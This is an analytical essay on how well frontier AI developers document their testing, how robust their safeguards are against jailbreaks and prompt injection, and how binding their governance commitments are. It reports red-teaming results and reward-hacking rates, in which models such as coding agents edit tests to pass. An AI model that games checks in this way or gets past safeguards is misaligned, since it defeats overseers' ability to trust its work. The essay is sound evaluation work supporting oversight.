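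No test came close to meeting all the criteria. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 at least partially, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. In the o3 report, a test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20, while a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. A company's documentation of one test is therefore a poor guide to its documentation of others.

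The three companies also left out different things. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A report combining the best reporting from all three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partially and eight of them fully.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They omitted some of the most useful information for judging a test, including example questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in making them. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

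Some of these omissions have legitimate reasons. Sample questions could reveal dangerous information or end up in a model's training data, and elicitation methods could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies redact the most sensitive parts and show the full details to an independent third party, who could publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

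An omission doesn't prove that the company skipped the work, either. OpenAI states in its safety framework that it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which signal that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The company had apparently decided internally what would change its mind, but didn't include this in the o3 report. A company that had never considered the question would get the same mark under STREAM.

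The comparison is also more than a year old. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed, and FLI's evidence supports this for OpenAI. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 compares the model with twelve experts with PhDs on one troubleshooting test and gives their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. It also says the model stayed below preset numerical thresholds on the biology tests most relevant to OpenAI's highest risk tier.

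A broader study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, looked at whether readers can verify what developers claim. The paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project.

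| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule's repeated resampling gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the 38.1%, presumably a 95% confidence interval, so chance in the choice of claims can't explain the low figure. Safety claims did worse than the rest, perhaps because they tend to be broader. A company can support a claim about a benchmark score by publishing the score and the method, but supporting a claim that a model is safe is much harder.

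These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to the long reports that Anthropic or OpenAI publish, because most Hugging Face model cards are much shorter and describe less powerful models. The percentages also measure whether claims are supported, not whether they are accurate. A developer might have tested its model thoroughly and then summarised the work in one unsupported sentence.

### The 2025 criticism and the turn to safeguards

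Stein-Perlman's main complaint in June 2025 was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and concluded that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. In biology, the results often seemed to suggest the opposite. OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said that the first was close to saturation, and that on the other three the model matched or substantially outperformed experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew that they couldn't already do so.

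Anthropic said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable, which is true but doesn't show that it was safe. Stein-Perlman was less critical of DeepMind's cybersecurity results. He thought the low scores suggested that the models weren't dangerous, and objected only that DeepMind hadn't stated its thresholds.

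One commenter on the essay defended the companies' high thresholds. Benchmarks don't require a model to remember things over a long project or to learn as it goes, so a model could outscore experts on them and still be of little help to someone building a weapon. This argument is reasonable and may be close to what the companies believed. But if high scores are such weak evidence of real danger, the tests can't do much to rule danger out either, yet the companies presented them as evidence that their models were safe.

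The companies partly defend their elicitation in their own documents. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 report that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model might be able to do. This is honest, but it makes the company's conclusion harder to defend. A lower bound can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but to show that it is safe, the company also needs some idea of how far the model's true capability might exceed that bound.

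By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for releasing these models now depended on safeguards, mainly filters to block harmful answers and security to prevent theft. A weak biology test does less damage under this approach, because a company that assumes its model is dangerous and protects it accordingly won't leave the protections off if the test underestimates the model's ability.

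However, the companies still claimed that dangerous capabilities were absent, though mostly more extreme ones. FLI's evidence shows that Anthropic applied strong safeguards to Opus 4.7 but concluded that the model could not help to produce novel biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" tier for biology but not in the "Critical" tier above it. Google said that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below even the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research showed that conclusions like these still depend on good elicitation and clear thresholds.

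### Evidence about how companies test

FLI's reviewers found three gaps that were nearly universal among the nine companies. The first was in human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without help from an AI system. These trials assess misuse more directly than a benchmark can, because they measure what people manage to do with the model. No company had run one on the flagship model that FLI assessed, though some had run them on earlier models. Anthropic ran trials with Opus 4.6, and Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

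Skipping an uplift trial can be reasonable if a new model is only slightly better than one that has already had one. But a report can make the omission easy to miss. Anthropic said its general process for assessing biological risk includes uplift trials, then said it had used only other methods for Opus 4.7. Someone who read the general description and skimmed the rest could think Anthropic had run a trial.

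The second gap was in independent review of the companies' own evaluations, in which an outsider checks whether a company ran its tests properly and interpreted them fairly. This differs from external testing, in which outsiders run their own tests on the model. FLI's evidence sheet has "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. That shows only that no company had disclosed such a review, but companies have good reason to publicise one, so there were probably few or none.

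The third concerned companies' internal use of models before release. OpenAI told FLI that external testing of its model finished after broad internal use had begun. FLI describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but Meta also said in FLI's survey that its external tests had finished before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google didn't answer. OpenAI looks worse than they do on this point partly because it disclosed more.

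FLI's survey also has some information on time and access that the companies' safety reports often lack:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous access for an outside tester | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | Not given |
| Least restricted version provided | Without training to refuse harmful requests, and without filters | Without filters | Without training to refuse harmful requests, and without filters |
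| Limits on number of queries | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped |

Google's testers had a harder job than OpenAI's or Meta's. Turning off the filters doesn't remove a model's own tendency to refuse, so a Gemini model might fail a test because it declined to try. The time limits also matter, because two or three weeks may be enough to run a set of benchmarks but would hardly be enough to recruit novices and teach them to work in a laboratory.

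The survey answers still come from the companies. There is little independent evidence on testing time, and even less on staffing. Reed and colleagues cite a 2025 *Financial Times* article headlined "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time" as evidence that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure. FLI asked each company roughly how many technical staff its safety research teams had, and only Z.ai gave a figure, saying it had more than ten. Those people work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, so even this figure is little help in estimating how many people test for dangerous capabilities.

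OpenAI told FLI that outside testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google also has the final say over its model cards. This control doesn't always distort the findings. METR published its own account of testing for OpenAI and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review.

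Still, evaluators have had to negotiate for independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Reuters' sources said the companies feared that evaluators working inside one company could take trade secrets to another. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

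Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Disputes will arise even when both sides have good intentions, because a company sometimes wants to keep secret the information a reader needs to judge the risk. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions.

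### Which details are informative

The most informative details are ones a company could not honestly publish without having done the testing. For example, it can't say how much a score rose with better tools or more attempts unless it ran the test under both conditions. The comparison also gives readers some idea of how far the reported score might fall below the model's full ability. A confidence interval based on repeated runs is useful for similar reasons, though it measures only random variation and won't show whether the elicitation was poor throughout.

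A threshold is informative if the company set it before seeing the results and explains what it means. Otherwise the company could choose one that the model falls below. Stein-Perlman could judge Anthropic's thresholds for Claude 4 only because Anthropic had published them, and he thought at least two were absurd. Companies needn't follow their thresholds mechanically. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together, and ask only that it state in advance what sort of results would suggest a higher risk.

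Readers learn little from the name of an outside tester unless the report also states which version of the model the tester had, how long they had it, who paid them and whether they could publish without approval. If the tester has published their own account, readers can compare it with the company's.

The number of tests in a report is a poor guide to the quality of the testing, partly because the company may not have based its conclusions on them. In its report on Opus 4.7, Anthropic listed several tests of the model's ability to do AI research. According to FLI, these didn't determine its conclusion that the model was below the relevant threshold. That conclusion depended on a measure of how fast Claude models were improving and on a judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on how employees used the model. A short report can also make testing look less thorough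 than it was. Google's short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of its methods.

Neither Reed and colleagues nor Mahule compared document quality with an independent measure of test quality, so their results can't show that companies with fuller reports test better. The few cases in which outsiders repeated a company's tests suggest that detail is more useful for exposing weak testing than for confirming strong testing. Anthropic's low RE-Bench score for Sonnet 3.7 drew criticism because Anthropic had published it and METR had run the same tasks. If Anthropic had said only that the model was below its threshold, nobody outside the company could have compared its score with METR's.

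## Whether better-documented models have stronger safeguards

Outsiders can check a developer's safeguards more easily than its testing, by sending the released model requests that it is supposed to refuse. The model's responses don't depend on the developer's documentation, so a company with excellent filters would do well even if its documentation were terrible. This kind of test therefore largely avoids the shared evidence that weakens FLI's grades.

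Such tests also let outsiders compare developers, which is hard to do from the companies' own reports. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wrote in *HELM Safety* that developers who published safety results generally used a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. They cited a March 2024 count showing that evaluators of the most advanced models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. The non-profit FAR.AI observed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of the previous version. This can show that the safeguards have improved, but not whether they are good.

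Attacking a released model can miss some of the developer's safeguards. If the tester scores only the model's answers, a developer that bans a malicious user an hour later gets no credit for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) also argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, so some known weaknesses may never reach the developer or the public.

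### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the results of attacks on the flagship models of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The attackers tried to get the models to help with hacking, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These could be combined into more than 100 million complete attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker designed another 500. They first tried the attacks on small samples of harmful requests, then tried those that did well on the full set of 360, which had 72 requests in each of five domains. Three automated graders judged whether each answer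 complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained enough harmful detail. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, so more than three quarters of them worked reliably on Grok. No attack of either kind was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

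FAR.AI also estimated the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak for an attacker who uses its tools and picks combinations at random. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search never succeeded against the other two models, so FAR.AI could only give a lower bound of about $14,000.

These amounts rank the models more reliably than they measure the differences between them. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4%. Grok's rate was 6.3%, at least 16 times as high, but the costs differ by a factor of about 240. The rest of that difference must come from other parts of the calculation, such as the price of querying each model. Timm and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the cost, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

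The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attempts and wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successes. If the graders missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, below the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the zeros for Claude and GPT don't rule out attacks that work most of the time.

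A more serious limit is that FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. It left out methods that study a model's refusals and adapt to them, because running these on so many requests would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported in a talk that every system his team had tested could be broken with enough effort, though the effort varied a lot. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he said the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. FAR.AI's result is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much harder to break than the other two models, but only weak evidence that they were secure.

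Even independent testers can overstate their results in a summary. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because it required an attack to work in only one domain, and the expert's 500 attacks included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

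### Cheating, hidden instructions and unnecessary refusals

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests and sells security for AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own results. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Some of the tests involve attackers, and others measure bad behaviour that nobody asked for.

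One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. An AI agent told to fix a program, for instance, might edit the test that checks it. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The news site iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports further figures from the tracker: 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

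Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

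Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Unlike FAR.AI's measure, this one counts an attack that succeeds once, even if it works on nothing else. These low rates aren't necessarily reassuring, since an attacker can usually try again, and iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

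FAR.AI's leaderboard does not account for how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score in that domain. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tried to correct for this in its Safety Index, also launched in December. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index tests models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

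The index combines five evaluations. One is based on Scale AI's *Fortress*, which has more than 1,000 expert-written prompts asking for help with weapons, political violence or crime, each paired with a harmless request. Another, which Artificial Analysis developed itself, tests whether models still refuse when prompts use common methods of getting around refusals.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, including any filters they use. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. This is realistic, because a malicious user who downloaded the model would be unlikely to install the filter too. But the index therefore measures a company's whole system when the model is closed and only the model when it is open-weight. If Alibaba or DeepSeek released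 an excellent filter alongside an open-weight model, the filter would not raise the model's score.

Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. A low score on the index could therefore reflect a company's decision to publish the model's weights, which is itself a form of openness, and be a poor measure of how hard the company worked on safeguards.

### How the results fit with documentation

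The table compares the attack and behaviour results with two measures of documentation: FLI's Information Sharing grade, and the ten points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index that cover a model's risks and the steps taken against them. A dash means there is no figure.

| Developer | Information Sharing grade | Transparency points on risks (of 10) | Cost to find a universal jailbreak | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
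|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | 7 | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | Close behind Google |
| OpenAI | B- | 7 | Over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) | – |
| Google DeepMind | B- | 3 | $278 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon), 2.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
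| xAI | D | 0 | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | Among the worst | 64.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | Among the worst | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI fit the idea that better-documented models have stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose a lot about safety, and their models resisted FAR.AI's attacks and rarely cheated. xAI discloses little, and its models did badly on both tests. FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested the models directly, so the match between disclosure and test results can't come from both being based on the same documents.

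Google DeepMind is the main exception. It has the same Information Sharing grade as OpenAI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost at most a fiftieth as much to break as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be partly because half of the grade's indicators concern voluntary cooperation, which doesn't show how well the company's filters work.

The narrower transparency points rank the four companies in the same order as FAR.AI's costs, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied, followed by Google and then xAI. The full transparency score differs by putting Google ahead of OpenAI. This suggests that a company's disclosures about risks and safeguards are a better guide to the strength of its safeguards than its general openness.

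This evidence is only suggestive. The points describe models from spring 2025, which are more than a year older than most of the models FAR.AI tested. With four companies, even a perfect match isn't statistically significant, and it's easy to find one by trying several measures and keeping the best. The ten points also agreed slightly less well with FLI's overall safety ratings than the full transparency score did.

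Money can't be the whole explanation, because Google is one of the richest companies in the world and could have afforded defences as good as Anthropic's. More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards either. Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and he attributed the improvements to engineering effort.

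Google may have put more effort into stopping prompt injection than into stopping chemical weapons misuse. Its success against prompt injection shows that it can build strong defences, and it has a commercial reason to build that one, because businesses will stop buying its AI agents if the agents leak their emails. Most people at risk from a chemical weapon, by contrast, don't choose which AI model to buy. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why Google could rank first on one kind of safeguard and third of four on the other.

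Alibaba is an exception in the other direction. It received a D for Information Sharing, but its benchmark results were better than FLI's reviewers expected. Those benchmarks don't show how its models would have done in FAR.AI's tests, which covered only closed-weight models from four companies. HELM Safety, one of the benchmarks behind FLI's Current Harms grade, covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A model could handle these well and still be easy to trick into helping with a nerve agent. FLI also noted that Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave, so the gap between its disclosure and its results may be smaller than the D suggests.

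### What the developers had said

FAR.AI's results fit the documents for the specific models it tested somewhat better than they fit FLI's company-wide grades. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro was far shorter than Anthropic's report on Fable 5, but the companies' conclusions about risk were more informative than the difference in length.

Google had put Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic had treated GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 (the predecessor of the Opus model FAR.AI tested) as needing strong safeguards. The companies that said their models might be dangerous had protected them better, so a reader in spring 2026 could have guessed from these decisions alone which models would be hardest to break.

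This makes sense, because strong safeguards are expensive and annoy legitimate users, so a company that thinks its model is harmless has little reason to add them. But the company then depends heavily on its own tests. If Google underestimated what Gemini 3.1 Pro could do, for example because of poor elicitation, the weak safeguards would have done little to stop misuse. FAR.AI's results can't settle whether Google was wrong, because its graders checked whether answers were detailed and on topic, not whether they would have enabled someone to build a weapon.

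xAI's record is less consistent. It too had acknowledged that its most powerful models might be dangerous in biology, yet the expert's attacks still included ten universal jailbreaks in that domain for Grok 4.3. They included none for Grok 4.5, so xAI had apparently fixed something. In the other four domains, though, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

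Comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide how weak its safeguards are relative to those of other models. xAI could truthfully have announced that Grok 4.5 was far more resistant to attacks in biology than Grok 4.3, without mentioning that it was the easiest of the four flagship models to break. Anthropic made the same type of comparison in November, when it said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1. FAR.AI's result gives some reason to think that Fable 5.1's safeguards are a high standard, but the result is for Fable 5, two versions before Fable 5.2.

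Outside tests of this sort also help show whether developers with weak safeguards can't build better ones or have neglected to. FAR.AI based its minimum standard for safeguards on defences that other developers have described publicly and already use. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that developers of closed models have a good set of tools for preventing misuse, and that it isn't particularly hard to make a model very secure by using all of them. If that's right, companies with weak safeguards mostly know what to do and haven't done it, and the better-documented companies have made it easier for them to catch up.

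### Differences within companies

Reward-hacking rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so no single grade for the company could predict both. Some of the difference may reflect progress, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is older than the Gemini 4 models, and some may arise because Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models. But the tracker lists reports for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon dated six days apart, and Hydrogen's rate was more than twice Neon's.

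Google's documentation also varies a lot between models, as Staufer and colleagues' scores showed. Someone could therefore score the safety report for each of the 78 models on Gray Swan's tracker and check whether the better-documented Gemini models are also better protected.

### The testers' ties to developers

The testers are independent of the developers' documents but not entirely independent of the developers. FAR.AI does red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) for leading AI companies. Gray Swan has closer ties. When it raised $40 million in May, Gray Swan (2026) said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used its services and that 11 recent system cards cited it. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* also lists Google DeepMind and xAI as clients, and notes that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI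 Foundation.

An OpenAI model then came first in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. Other results count against favouritism, although this one might suggest it. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) based a study of prompt injection on one of Gray Swan's competitions. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google, helped write the study, yet Google's models came first on that benchmark. Gray Swan also says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what they report.

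Developers' familiarity with Gray Swan's attacks is probably a bigger problem than favouritism. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private attacks on unreleased models, with full transcripts, as well as training to make models safer. A developer that buys these services can fix the weaknesses Gray Swan tends to find, and may then do better on Gray Swan's public tests than it would against an attacker with different habits. The developers that work most closely with outside testers also tend to name them in their safety reports. This could explain some of the agreement between documentation and test results, even if nobody is biased.

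## Written governance commitments and what companies did

Outsiders can check a company's decision-making by comparing what it promised with what it later does, since they can't test it with attacks as they can its filters. The comparison works only if the promises are specific enough that the company could clearly break them.

### What makes a written commitment bind

A commitment needs a threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, a named person or body who decides, and a consequence in order to constrain a company. For example, a company might promise that if novices using its model complete more than 30% of the steps towards making a nerve agent in a laboratory trial, its risk officer will withhold the model until outside attackers have spent 100 hours failing to get past its filters. Without the trial, the model could reach the threshold without anyone knowing. Without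 the risk officer, the decision might fall to whoever most wants to launch. If the company promises only to "consider" withholding the model, it can keep that promise and still launch.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections that each level required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

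Most frameworks are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a score from 0% to 100%, and a firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

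| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
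| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best of all peers | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% | 51% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. But the median company scores 18% and could nearly triple that by adopting commitments its competitors have already written down. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the score in the last row is 75%.

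Thresholds are especially weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Consequences are often optional, since most companies use phrases like "as appropriate" even about pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic documents anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

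The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar gaps in 2026. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind lacks a clear decision-making authority, and Meta gives its board no stated power over launches. The institute drew on SaferAI's evidence, so its review is not independent confirmation.

Some companies deliberately leave parts out of their written commitments. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that in 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early. This is a reasonable argument, since some tests fixed in 2023 would be very poor now. But the more freedom a company has to choose its test, the harder it is for anyone else to say that a model has crossed the threshold.

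SaferAI's scores measure only the wording of companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may underrate a company with strong internal practices and a sparse framework, and overrate one that promises a lot and does little. For example, Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and how Meta will monitor models after release, while FLI rates Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The study covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. According to FLI, SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so current scores may differ.

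### Promises that outsiders could check

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which is the simplest of their promises to check. Stelling and colleagues name 12 companies that did so and six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). It is striking that a third of these 18 companies failed to publish one, since doing so only required writing a document. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a similarly uneven record on earlier voluntary commitments.

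Mistral responded to FLI's criticism of its safety record by telling Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, and that businesses using its open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about how FLI rates safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't publish a framework. Cohere and Nvidia, after all, published frameworks that concentrate on risks in particular fields of use, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

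xAI published a framework but then did not follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The missing model card was a broken promise. The missing thresholds were not, because xAI had taken them out, but for anyone relying on the framework they may matter more.

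Whistleblowing policies are harder to check, though employees who suffer retaliation sometimes go public. FLI found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details in FLI's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The better policies offer several ways to report a concern and some protection from retaliation, but even the best of them score at or near zero on parts of how reports should be handled, such as standards for investigating them.

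FLI's reviewers judged four companies' records to be inconsistent with policy. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also cited complaints of retaliation and employees' dissent over military contracts at Google DeepMind, the alleged firing of an employee at OpenAI, and retaliation at Alibaba against someone who had reported a sexual assault.

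Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. Enforcing a non-disparagement agreement comes close to contradicting a policy that encourages people to speak up. Employees' objections to a military contract are evidence that a company broke its whistleblowing policy only if it punished them for objecting. Alibaba treated a whistleblower badly, but FLI recommends that it establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, so it isn't clear which written policy it violated. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no reported incidents. Some reviewers gave them credit for this, while others thought there was too little to evaluate. The lack of reports could mean that nobody was mistreated or that nobody felt able to complain.

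### The pause pledges

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, every version included a pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

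The argument is coherent, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023. It may have expected competitors or governments to follow its example by now. Still, a promise to stop is most useful when stopping has serious drawbacks, and Anthropic withdrew this one on the grounds that the drawbacks might become too great, for society as well as for the company.

Two narrower promises to delay replaced it. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

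Both promises therefore stop applying if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. That is probably the case most of the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

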